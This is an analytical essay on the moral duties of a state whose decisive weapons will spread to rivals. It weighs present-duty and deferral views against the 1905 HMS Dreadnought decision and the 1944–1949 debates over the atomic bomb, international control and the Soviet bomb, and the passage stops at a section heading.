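# What a State Owes When Its Decisive Weapons Will Spread to Others

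## The question, and how a decisive weapon spreads

A decisive military technology is a weapon or capability that lets one side settle a conflict largely on its own terms while only that side has it. Such monopolies tend not to last, because rivals copy the weapon, steal it, buy it or develop it themselves. The spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make it, to actors that lacked it is usually called proliferation. The lead time is how long it takes a rival to acquire a comparable capability after the first holder does. Political scientists have mostly studied how long lead times last and who gains from them. This section builds on their work to address a moral question. If a state can foresee that its rivals will get its weapon, does it already owe anything to anyone when it builds, uses, sells or guards that weapon, or may it leave the matter to later negotiation?

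The British Admiralty faced a version of this in 1905, when Britain had more than forty battleships and Germany about twenty. It decided to build HMS Dreadnought, which was so much stronger than any other ship that it made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's. The lead Britain had built up over decades no longer counted for much, and any navy with enough money could compete from nearly the same starting point. Should the Admiralty have weighed that before it started building?

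### Two views of the first holder's duty

On the present-duty view, the first holder must weigh the later spread of its weapon in today's decisions to build, use, transfer and guard it. The argument is that spread is foreseeable, and that the first holder's conduct affects how soon the weapon spreads, who gets it and what customs develop around its use. Some of that influence disappears once others have the weapon. The people it will harm in ten years count as much as those it would harm today, so a government that ignores what it can foresee and could alter is negligent. A state could weigh the spread of a weapon and still build it, but the weighing must be capable of changing the decision, because otherwise the duty is a formality.

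On the deferral view, a state should base its current decisions on its present needs and leave the spread of the weapon to later negotiation. A government answers for people who are under threat now, and it can't predict well who will hold the weapon in ten years or in what form. Holding back does not oblige a rival who is already developing the weapon to do the same. Arms control (agreed limits on the making, holding, testing, transfer or use of weapons) also needs a counterpart with something to give up, which a state without the weapon arguably lacks. Someone who defers may still care about proliferation but expect later negotiators to handle it better because they will know more.

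Much of this disagreement is about two factual questions. One is whether the first holder's early choices affect the spread much. If they have no effect, there is nothing to weigh. The other is whether its bargaining position improves or weakens with time, which American officials argued over in 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. If the position improves, waiting might be the sensible way to meet even a present duty.

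It also matters which decision is at stake. A duty could arise at any of five:

1. Developing: whether to research and build the weapon at all, and how fast.
2. First use: whether to fire it in war or show it in public, and against what target.
3. Transfer: whether to sell, lend, license or give away the weapon, its parts or the training that goes with it.
4. Custody: how well to guard the plans, the materials, the people and the finished weapons.
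5. The offer of limits: whether and when to propose arms control to rivals, with some means of verification, so that each party can check that the others keep the agreement.

A state can have a good excuse at one of these points and none at another. For example, fear that an enemy is about to finish the same weapon is a reason to develop it, but not to leave the plans in an unlocked office or sell the weapon to a third country.

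### The channels of spread

The easiest thing for a rival to learn is that the weapon works. The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls the moment when a first mover's action makes a weapon's full potential reasonably well known the "demonstration point". The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work identifies Hiroshima as that moment for the atomic bomb. Such proof helps imitators. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) lists among the classic advantages of coming second that a state can avoid the pioneer's mistakes and projects that turn out to be technically impossible. The first holder has more control over this channel than over most of the others, since it chooses whether, when and how to reveal the weapon, but it cannot take the proof back afterwards.

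Independent discovery is nearly the opposite case. Engineers in several countries read the same science and notice the same possibilities, and the first holder can do little about it except keep secret which lines of research succeeded.

Espionage and theft depend heavily on how well a state guards its secrets. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and gained access to about fifty terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. Stolen information may still be less useful than it looks. The Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how to make the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to use it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union solved this problem by buying better machines from a Japanese firm, Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls.

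Using a weapon exposes it to capture. When an American F-117 stealth aircraft came down in Serbia in 1999, China obtained it and could study its stealth features. A first holder limits this risk by choosing where it sends its best equipment, but it accepts some risk whenever it fights over hostile ground.

A first holder that sells or gives away a weapon has full control until the handover and much less afterward. Russia licensed China to produce its Su-27 fighter, but in 2004 China broke the agreement to build its own version. A buyer can also give others access, as when China gained access to American F-16s through Pakistan. Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), lists export controls, intellectual property protection and anti-proliferation treaties as legal means of slowing the spread, and says the treaties exist because the technical barriers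 are not high enough. He also criticizes the Gillis for saying little about the arms trade, fairly, since it appears often in their own examples.

The last channel is imitation of doctrine, the way a force organises itself and fights. *Cultural foundations of military diffusion* (2006) traces the spread of new practices to the example of innovating states and to social networks that cross borders. Even if a first holder refuses to train foreign officers, it cannot stop them from watching a war. Watching may not be enough, though, since after 1945 aircraft carriers spread much further than the ability to conduct carrier warfare.

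### Who can adopt a weapon, and how fast

A state needs more than knowledge of a weapon to field it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) argues that an adopter needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls this adoption-capacity theory. The financial cost depends mainly on the price per unit, and it is lower where the technology also has civilian uses. Organisational capacity is harder to measure. Horowitz estimates it from how broadly a force defines its task, how much it spends on experiments and how long it has gone since a change of regime or a lost war, on the assumption that older organisations are more rigid. When either requirement is higher, the weapon spreads more slowly and a given state is less likely to try to adopt it.

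He draws consequences for the balance of power as well. Expensive innovations tend to reinforce the powers that already lead, and cheap ones threaten them. A first mover keeps its advantage longest where the innovation demands deep organisational change. His four cases vary on both counts:

| Innovation | Financial cost | Organisational change | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most navies turned to submarines and anti-ship missiles instead |
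| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Few states at first, with falling costs opening the door to more |
| Dreadnought-type battleships | Medium | Medium | Rival navies followed within a few years |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it; the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

The nuclear row gives reason to doubt that cost will keep a weapon rare. According to Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz expects nuclear programmes to become cheaper as information circulates and more scientists gain experience, and he regards even a rudimentary bomb as enormously powerful. If so, the first holder will lose part of its lead time whatever it does.

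A reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies complains that the theory covers supply and neglects demand. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in the world, while South Korea gave up its programme once the United States had extended nuclear protection to it. The reviewer also suspects that the idea of organisational capacity is circular, since an observer may infer that a state had the capacity from the fact that it succeeded. The neglect of demand matters more here, because how badly other states want a weapon depends partly on how the first holder treats them. Threats raise demand and credible protection can lower it, so the first holder can influence spread in a way that a theory of money and organisation leaves out.

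Andrea and Mauro Gilli dispute Horowitz's claim that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. They accept that this was roughly true around 1900 but argue that advanced weapons are now too complex to copy easily. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-22 of the 2000s on 1.7 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, and tiny errors can bring the aircraft down. A state that copies such a weapon therefore needs laboratories, test facilities, machine tools and a skilled workforce nearly equal to the innovator's, which the Gillis call absorptive capacity. It also needs tacit knowledge, which engineers gain from experience and cannot fully write down, and thousands of people may each hold a piece of it.

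Their neatest evidence comes from the United States, which from the 1990s repeatedly failed to remake Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and almost all the experts had retired or left. It took ten years and more than $90 million to succeed. Their main case is China, which had the stolen data, the wrecked F-117 and Russian help, and spent some $22 billion on combat aircraft engines between 2010 and 2015. Yet its J-20 stealth fighter entered service only in 2017, about twenty years after the programme began, and the Gillis judged it still inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and electronics.

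Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, that imitation had become "way more difficult than it used to be", not that it had become impossible. In 2014 testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, foreign access had a larger role, with components and technology bought or stolen from abroad combining with better manufacturing to raise the quality of Chinese weapons. The two accounts are compatible because the Gillis ask whether China matched the best aircraft in the world, while the testimony concerns whether China's weapons improved.

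A first holder may have reason to worry even if other states improve without reaching parity, since a crude nuclear bomb still destroys a city. The Gillis' argument seems strongest for weapons like fighters and submarines, where a second-rate copy loses to the original, and weak wherever a second-rate copy is good enough. In the same interview, Mauro Gilli cited drones in support of the argument, saying that reliable ones were hard to build and needed infrastructure that most countries lacked. The mass use of cheap drones by both sides in Ukraine since 2022 weakens that example.

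### HMS Dreadnought

The Gillis chose Dreadnought as their example of a weapon that was easy to copy, and it is also a good example of a leader undoing its own lead. Workers at Portsmouth laid the keel on 2 October 1905, and the ship entered service on 2 December 1906. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships typically had four, and its steam turbines drove it at 21 knots. Gilli and Gilli put its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. One such ship could hardly have decided a war, but a squadron of them facing no equal might have, and the type was decisive only in that sense.

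Germany responded quickly, laying down the four ships of the Nassau class in 1907. The first entered service in October 1909, so Britain's lead lasted just under three years. By August 1914 Britain had twenty dreadnought battleships in service and Germany about fourteen. Britain's advantage had shrunk from better than two to one in the older type to roughly three to two in dreadnoughts. In Strategic Studies Quarterly, Chavez reports Horowitz's explanation that, after an initial period of inferiority, the change helped newcomers such as Germany gain on Britain because they had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon.

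German quality caught up too. By 1910–11 German firms were making their own modern turbines, some better than the British ones. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets fired with similar accuracy. The British scored 117 hits, 2.45 percent of the shells they fired, and the Germans 83, or 2.3 percent. British companies had helped a little. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German navy, got one of them to set up a turbine plant in Germany, and his navy bought a British rangefinder to test against its own.

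Farley thinks this happened so quickly partly because Dreadnought recombined existing technologies, so rivals already had most of the parts. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, replying in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), call shipbuilding the aerospace industry of its day and point out that several of the components were barely out of development. Both could be right, because the parts were new but Britain was not the only country that had them.

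Rivals were about to build such ships anyway, which is a strong defence of the Admiralty against any charge of recklessness. Farley notes that Japan and the United States "arrived at the idea first", and the dates support him. The US Congress authorised two all-big-gun battleships in March 1905. Japan laid down the Satsuma that May, five months before Britain laid down Dreadnought. The Satsuma was planned with twelve 12-inch guns, although she eventually received a mixed armament. If Britain had held back, its older battleships would still have lost their value a few years later, and some other navy would have had the head start. The decision to build therefore looks defensible even to someone who thinks the Admiralty had a duty to consider the spread.

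The reply fits some rivals better than others. German designers had known of the all-big-gun concept since 1903 but went on drawing the older type until late 1905. Tirpitz opposed more capable ships because their cost would endanger the political coalition that paid for his fleet, but Dreadnought forced him to build them. American or Japanese ships might have done the same later, but nobody can say how much later.

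Brazil is an even clearer example. Its legislature had voted money for a conventional fleet in 1904, but the government switched to three dreadnoughts after HMS Dreadnought appeared. British yards built the first two. Argentina then ordered two from American yards, and Chile ordered two from British ones. The Ottoman Empire also ordered dreadnoughts from Britain, with the same 13.5-inch guns as the newest British ships. When war came in 1914, the British government seized one of them, Reşadiye, and added her to its own fleet as HMS Erin.

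The claim that "they would have got it anyway" must therefore be judged separately for each recipient and each decision. The test is to compare when a rival got the weapon with when it would have got it if the leader had acted differently. If the dates are the same, the spread would have happened regardless. If the actual date is earlier, the leader hastened the spread, and if the rival would never otherwise have had the weapon, the leader caused it. Building Dreadnought made little difference to the American timetable but probably a good deal to the German one. Letting British yards take foreign orders was a separate decision, about transfer, and the plans of Japan and the United States do not excuse it.

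Almost any weapon spreads eventually, so saying that its spread was inevitable settles little. A few years' delay can matter a lot if people use the time to build defences or reach agreements. Whether a state is morally responsible for spread that it only hastened, when another government made the final choice, is a separate question. No record shows when a rival would have acquired the weapon if the first state had not acted, so historians have to estimate that date from what rivals were designing, funding and rejecting at the time. They have unusually good evidence for Germany between 1903 and 1905.

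## The atomic bomb in 1945: bargain before use, or use and bargain later

Before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan, a few officials and scientists argued about whether it should first tell other countries about the weapon and offer to put it under international control. Nearly all expected the American monopoly to end, but they disagreed about whether that should affect how the government first used the bomb. They wrote down their reasons before anyone knew the outcome, so their papers are useful for testing the present-duty and deferral views against a real decision.

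### The warnings of 1944

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, shared its work with Britain but not with the Soviet Union, although all three were allies against Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought this dangerous. According to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, he knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942 and was convinced that they would do everything they could to catch up, so he urged full publicity and international cooperation. President Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, met at Hyde Park, New York, in September 1944 and rejected a proposal to tell the world about "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb, with a view to an international agreement (*Aide-Mémoire of Conversation Between the President and the Prime Minister*, 1944). The copy in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube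 Alloys" Deal* (1944) shows that they also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Roosevelt did not show this agreement to his advisers. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, inferred its general content from a conversation a few days later. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he described telling the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, that Roosevelt had thought the matter "only part way through". Bush feared that an Anglo-American monopoly would push the Soviet Union into an extraordinary effort to build its own bomb.

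On 30 September Bush and his colleague James Conant sent Stimson a fuller memorandum. Its subjects, as listed in Burr (2005), *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, included the limits of secrecy, the danger of a global arms race and the prospect of hydrogen bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps toward International Control*, Bush and Conant proposed the free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation with unimpeded access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site in the world. *Biological warfare* (2012) reports that they also worked openly on rules for biological weapons, with the private aim of trying out the kind of regulation they would later recommend for the bomb. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever passed the atomic proposal on to Roosevelt, who died in April 1945.

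### What the Interim Committee decided

In early May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials, to advise President Truman on how to use the bomb and what atomic policy to follow after the war. The physicists Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton served as its Scientific Panel.

At the meeting of 31 May, Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might convince Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate over How to Use the Bomb* records the practical objections. The bomb might be a dud, the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and a demonstration could waste the shock of a new weapon. The group preferred to attack without warning and chose a war plant surrounded by workers' homes as the type of target. Burr reports the historian Barton Bernstein's view that this was an uneasy endorsement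 of terror bombing, since the homes would contain women and children.

The committee discussed the spread of the bomb at the same meetings. Most members wanted to protect the secrets for now but conceded that the monopoly would not last long. On 1 June the companies that had built the production plants, among them DuPont and Union Carbide, confirmed that the United States was some years ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was content to rely on that lead. Groves (1945) had argued in April, in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, that if the United States stayed ahead it would be much safer and the chances of preserving world peace would be "greatly increased". James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to build as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The committee tentatively settled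 on keeping nuclear superiority while seeking agreements with Moscow. When Stimson briefed Truman on 6 June, he insisted that the United States should disclose no secrets until a system of international control existed.

The committee considered the spread of the bomb as a question of postwar policy, while its recorded reasons for how to first use the bomb concerned the effect on Japan. In practice, this is close to the deferral view. It falls short on the present-duty view, because the discussion of spread apparently could not have changed the decision about use.

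### The Franck Report

On 2 June, Compton described these conclusions to the scientists of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project. They formed a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck, including Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American bomb project, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted its report. In *The Franck Report* (11 June 1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues asked the government to treat the use of the bomb as a matter of long-range policy rather than "military expediency".

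Franck and colleagues first ruled out three ways in which the United States might keep itself safe alone. Secrecy would fail because physicists elsewhere already knew the fundamental facts, and Soviet scientists had understood their implications by 1940. Cornering the uranium supply would fail because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had deposits of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else would not help much, since a rival who feared being outgunned might be more tempted to strike first, and surprise gave the attacker an enormous advantage. The United States was especially exposed because much of its industry and population was concentrated in a few large cities. Without an agreement, the only protection they could see was to scatter those cities and factories across the country, which they admitted would be staggeringly difficult.

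The Franck Report predicted that the nuclear arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the United States first revealed the weapon. It estimated that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level if the United States kept working hard.

The argument against a surprise attack on Japan then runs as follows:

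1. Effective international control of nuclear weapons is either achievable or not.
2. If it is achievable, it depends on trust, and a surprise attack would destroy that trust.
3. If it is not achievable, there will be an arms race, and an early attack would start it sooner and waste part of the American lead.
4. In either case the long-term cost of a surprise attack may outweigh the military gain.

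Franck and colleagues supported the second step by claiming that all the great powers would dread nuclear war, so only a lack of mutual trust could prevent an agreement. If a country secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it, they argued, other governments would find it hard to believe that it wanted to abolish the weapon. They recommended instead demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then say that it had the weapon, had chosen not to use it and was ready to join others in supervising it. It might still bomb Japan if Japan ignored an ultimatum and both the United Nations and the American public approved, in which case other nations would share the responsibility.

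The third step depends on timing. American scientists were about to learn how to turn common forms of uranium and thorium into bomb material, which would give the country a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, the United States would benefit if other nations could only guess whether the bomb worked and joined the race reluctantly.

Both branches oppose surprise use, which makes the argument look secure whatever the prospects for control. But the hopeful branch recommends an early demonstration instead, while the pessimistic branch recommends revealing nothing. Franck and colleagues recognised this difference and added that waiting might also be a mistake if Congress would not fund the work without a demonstration, or if continued secrecy aroused distrust. A government that accepted their whole argument would still have had to decide how likely an agreement was.

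The fourth step also depends on how much an immediate attack would achieve. Franck and colleagues doubted that the first, comparatively weak bombs would break Japan's will to resist, because ordinary bombing would already have burned most of its major cities. They did not estimate how many people would die if the war went on longer, and their critics focused on that omission.

Their reasoning was also mostly about American interests. They said the case for delay held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". A reader could accept all of it and conclude only that surprise use was imprudent. Establishing a duty to people outside the United States requires a further premise, which Szilard supplied a few weeks later.

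Franck carried the document to Washington on 12 June. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that the Secretary was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. Stimson may never have read it.

### The case for using the bomb first

Compton attached a critical note to the document before it went to more senior officials. He complained that Franck and his colleagues had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. He added that if the United States did not use the bomb in this war, the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would bring.

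Four days later, his panel reported in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) that scientists were divided. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that use would damage later negotiations. Others stressed that military use could save American lives. They also believed it would improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating this one weapon. The panel was closer to the second group. It could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

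Szilard asked Edward Teller, the physicist later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, to support him in opposing immediate use of the atomic bomb. Teller (1945) refused in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*. (The copy in Oppenheimer's papers is dated 2 July, while some printed versions have 4 July.) Teller saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. He argued that the more decisive a weapon was, the more certainly someone would use it in a real conflict, whatever agreements existed. He concluded that survival depended on getting rid of war itself, and that the public would support this only if it knew the facts. He wrote that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for making those facts known.

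Teller's argument is a serious rival to the Franck Report's more hopeful argument, because both start from concern about a future in which many countries have the bomb. Teller thought the destruction of a city would frighten people into accepting limits, whereas the Franck Report argued that it would make them distrust the country proposing those limits. Both effects could occur at once, since a frightened public might demand control while the Soviet government concluded that it needed its own bomb.

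The two sides also differed about who should decide. Teller wrote that scientists had no special say in the bomb's use just because they happened to have built it, and that their task was to end the secrecy so that the people could judge. The panel also said it had no special competence in political and military problems. But the public could not judge a weapon it had never heard of, and Teller expected the secrecy to lift only when the military situation allowed, which in this case meant after the decision had been made.

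Teller later changed his mind in part. Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, quotes his memoirs, in which Teller concluded that the scientists did bear a special responsibility and should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo. Wellerstein adds that the project put a huge effort into making the bomb deadlier and none into finding a workable way to demonstrate it without bloodshed. This weakens the panel's claim that it could propose no adequate demonstration, because the panel had about two weeks to think of one and nobody had been asked to try in the years before.

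### Telling the allies first

Accounts of the panel's reply often omit its first recommendation. The panel advised that, before using the bomb, the United States should tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China that it had made considerable progress on the weapon and might have it ready during the war. It also advised asking them how the development could improve international relations. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had gone further on 31 May when, according to the Nuclear Museum, he suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test in New Mexico.

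A government could therefore use the bomb against Japan and still start bargaining beforehand. This would not have met Franck's objection to surprise attack, but it would have given the Soviets one less reason for suspicion, because an ally would not have kept the whole project hidden from them.

On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its view that the bomb should be used without warning. It also advised Truman to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it on Japan, and thought he might propose later talks on making it "an aid to peace". Stimson repeated the advice on 3 July, according to *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. At the Potsdam Conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not mention talks. According to the Department of Energy,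 Truman did not know that Stalin had already learned of the bomb from Soviet spies.

### Szilard's moral plea

Szilard tried once more with a petition to the President. In his covering letter, *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller* (Szilard, 1945), he explained that he had based the petition on "purely moral considerations". He wrote that there were arguments from expediency on both sides, but that they required a thorough analysis of the postwar situation, which a short petition could not provide.

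Szilard dated the first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, 3 July. In the final version of 17 July, which Wellerstein reproduces in part, the signatories accepted that atomic attacks might be effective but objected that they would be unjustified unless the United States first published the terms it would impose on Japan and gave Japan a chance to surrender. This objection would apply equally if no other country could ever build the bomb.

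The signatories' second claim did concern the future. They wrote that the existing bombs were only a first step, and that a nation that set the precedent of using them might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". Franck had argued that America would suffer from an arms race, whereas the signatories argued that America might be answerable for what the race did to everyone, which is much closer to a moral duty. They did not explain how the first user could be responsible for bombs that other governments later chose to build and drop.

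The Nuclear Museum counts 69 signatures in Chicago and 67 at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

### The postponed bargain

A little over a month after Hiroshima, Stimson himself asked Truman to open talks at once. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dated 11 September, proposed approaching Moscow directly after discussion with the British. The United States would stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three countries would use one without the consent of all. They might also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy. France, China and the United Nations could come in later, since Stimson thought a large conference would produce only "loose debates".

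Stimson had held nearly the opposite view. In May, according to diary entries Burr cites, Stimson compared the American position to a "royal straight flush" and called the bomb a "master card". At Potsdam in July, he advised going slowly on disclosure and exploring how the American head start could help change the Soviet political system. By September he had decided that such pressure would cause resentment and make agreement less likely.

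His argument bears on whether a first holder's bargaining position improves with time. He accepted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might give Moscow the bomb a little sooner. But he cared much less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build one than about whether they would be willing partners when they did. If the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to build their own. On this account, the United States was losing Soviet trust by waiting, and that trust was more useful than lead time.

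Byrnes tested the rival theory that same month at a meeting of foreign ministers in London, where he expected the monopoly to make the Soviets more pliable. They refused to be intimidated, and at one point the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. Byrnes came home disillusioned, and by 10 October he was planning to urge Truman to delay international control. One conference is weak evidence, but it went as Stimson had predicted.

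Stimson's own plan fared no better. Its core was a direct approach to Moscow, but according to the Department of Energy, the Cabinet mostly debated whether to share secrets when it met on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. In polls that month, about 70 percent of the public and more than 90 percent of members of Congress opposed sharing them. Once the bomb was public and had apparently won the war, voters regarded it as national property. A president therefore had less freedom to bargain it away than he would have had while it was secret, which the deferral view tends to miss.

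In November Truman chose a slower plan that Bush had drafted. Countries would open their laboratories, then exchange practical information under inspection, and only at the end agree to use atomic energy solely for peaceful purposes. The American, British and Canadian leaders asked the United Nations to set up a commission to work out the details. Stimson had warned against this kind of multinational negotiation. It appealed to Byrnes partly because it let him put off substantive talks with the Soviets.

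*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* followed in March 1946, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired its board of consultants. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, bomb material and dangerous plants. No nation would legally own atomic weapons. The Authority would spread its plants across countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and facilities to respond with.

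The consultants accepted that control would somewhat speed up the loss of the American monopoly. They thought handing over theoretical knowledge might save a rival about a year, or perhaps no time at all, because producing a bomb would still require a large programme over many years. During the transition the bomb plants would stay in the United States, so America would be well placed if the plan collapsed. But the consultants did not say when the United States would give up its bombs. They left the order and timing of the steps to negotiation, as "problems which cannot be solved now". They thought timing could decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once accepted.

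Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the idea of an Authority but added swift punishment for violators, with no right of veto. The United States would dispose of its bombs only after a system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which a treaty would ban atomic weapons, existing stocks would be destroyed within three months, and controls would follow. He also refused to give up the veto. Each side was asking the other to make itself vulnerable first. Meanwhile, the Americans kept their bombs and tested two more in the Pacific that July. At the end of the year the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent the vote had no effect, and the talks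 petered out over the next two years.

### The Soviet bomb and what it does to the argument

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The estimates below show how accurately each forecaster predicted that lead. The estimates by Bush, Conant and Groves come from the Department of Energy, and the industrialists' estimate comes from its account of the Interim Committee.

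| Forecaster | Date | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | Three or four years |
| Groves | Spring 1945 | Twenty years |
| Industrialists advising the Interim Committee | June 1945 | Three to ten years |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | Three or four years to overcome the head start, eight to ten to draw even |
| Stimson | September 1945 | Four to twenty years |
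| *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* | March 1946 | Five to twenty years |

The government could not claim that the spread was unforeseeable, because some scientists had said before the bomb was used that the lead would be short. They were about right, and Groves's estimate was far off. But correctly predicting when a rival will get a weapon does not show that the forecaster's policy would have changed the date.

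Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that Truman might have changed the course of history by listening to Franck and his colleagues. She writes that they were ignored, the bombs fell and the arms race followed. If Truman had agreed with them, the bombings would not have happened. It is harder to say whether the arms race would have been avoided, because the Soviet programme began before Hiroshima.

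Stalin's government had restarted uranium research in 1942, partly because of reports from its spies in Britain, and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge the next year. The programme stayed small during the war, but the spies, some of whom acted on principle, kept Moscow well informed about the American work. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, the month Franck travelled to Washington. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the programme under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, and gave it priority for money and labour. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1949 closely copied the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme a year or two.

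This weakens the pessimistic branch of the Franck argument more than the hopeful one. Franck and colleagues wanted to keep rivals guessing about whether the bomb worked, but the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most, had part of the design, and its agents would have reported a successful test in New Mexico even if the United States had never bombed anyone. The argument keeps some force because Stalin had received reports for about three years without giving the project first priority, and he did so within two weeks of Hiroshima. Seeing the bomb destroy a city and give the Americans influence probably persuaded him where secret papers had not. Even so, his engineers had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium, and the first reactor to make plutonium in quantity did not run until 1948. Holding the bomb back might have delayed the Soviet test by months, or by a year or so.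 A delay long enough for the five or six years of stockpiling that Franck and colleagues had in mind seems unlikely.

Much of the damage to trust predated any decision about Japan, which weakens the case for the hopeful scenario. Stalin knew that his allies had hidden the project from him for years. A demonstration on an island would have spared two cities, but it could not have undone that secrecy. Trust may also not have been the only obstacle, though Franck and colleagues supposed it was. Inspection meant letting foreigners travel freely through a closed police state, and Stalin might have refused that no matter which American president proposed it. Stimson had said much the same in July.

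The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan does not settle whether an earlier offer would have worked, because by then Stalin had a large programme to give up and had watched Byrnes try to use the bomb as a threat. In early 1945 he would have had a much smaller programme to stop. An offer then would still have had a poor chance, maybe one in ten or less, but no one tried it. Vaynman (2005), in *Nuclear Time Capsule*, finds that neither the Interim Committee nor its panel seriously considered Franck's proposals for control.

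Truman kept quiet at Potsdam to protect a secret that Stalin already had through espionage, so an honest conversation of the kind the panel recommended would have given almost nothing away. Truman could not know that, but he did know that his advisers expected the monopoly to be short and had urged him to raise the possibility of future talks. Although cancelling or postponing the attack on Japan would have risked the lives of soldiers, prisoners and civilians for an uncertain benefit, he could have raised the subject of control with Stalin in July without delaying the attack.

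## Is a state responsible for what others later do with its weapon?

Szilard and his fellow petitioners left open how the first country to use atomic bombs could answer for what other governments later did with theirs. The argument they needed might go like this:

1. When a state decides what to do with a decisive weapon, it can foresee that others will probably acquire it and that some of them may do great harm with it.
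2. The state's decision contributes to that harm by making it likelier, earlier or worse.
3. The state could decide otherwise at an acceptable cost.
4. The interests of the future victims count, even if they are foreigners.
5. So the state must weigh that harm now, when it makes the decision.

The argument applies separately to each decision, so a premise that holds for selling a weapon may fail for inventing it. Premise 3 is stronger than the conclusion needs, since a government often has to weigh a harm to find out whether avoiding it would require too great a sacrifice. But if the government clearly has no acceptable alternative, weighing the harm serves no purpose. It is also disputed whether the government could leave the weighing to later negotiators.

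### What a government can foresee

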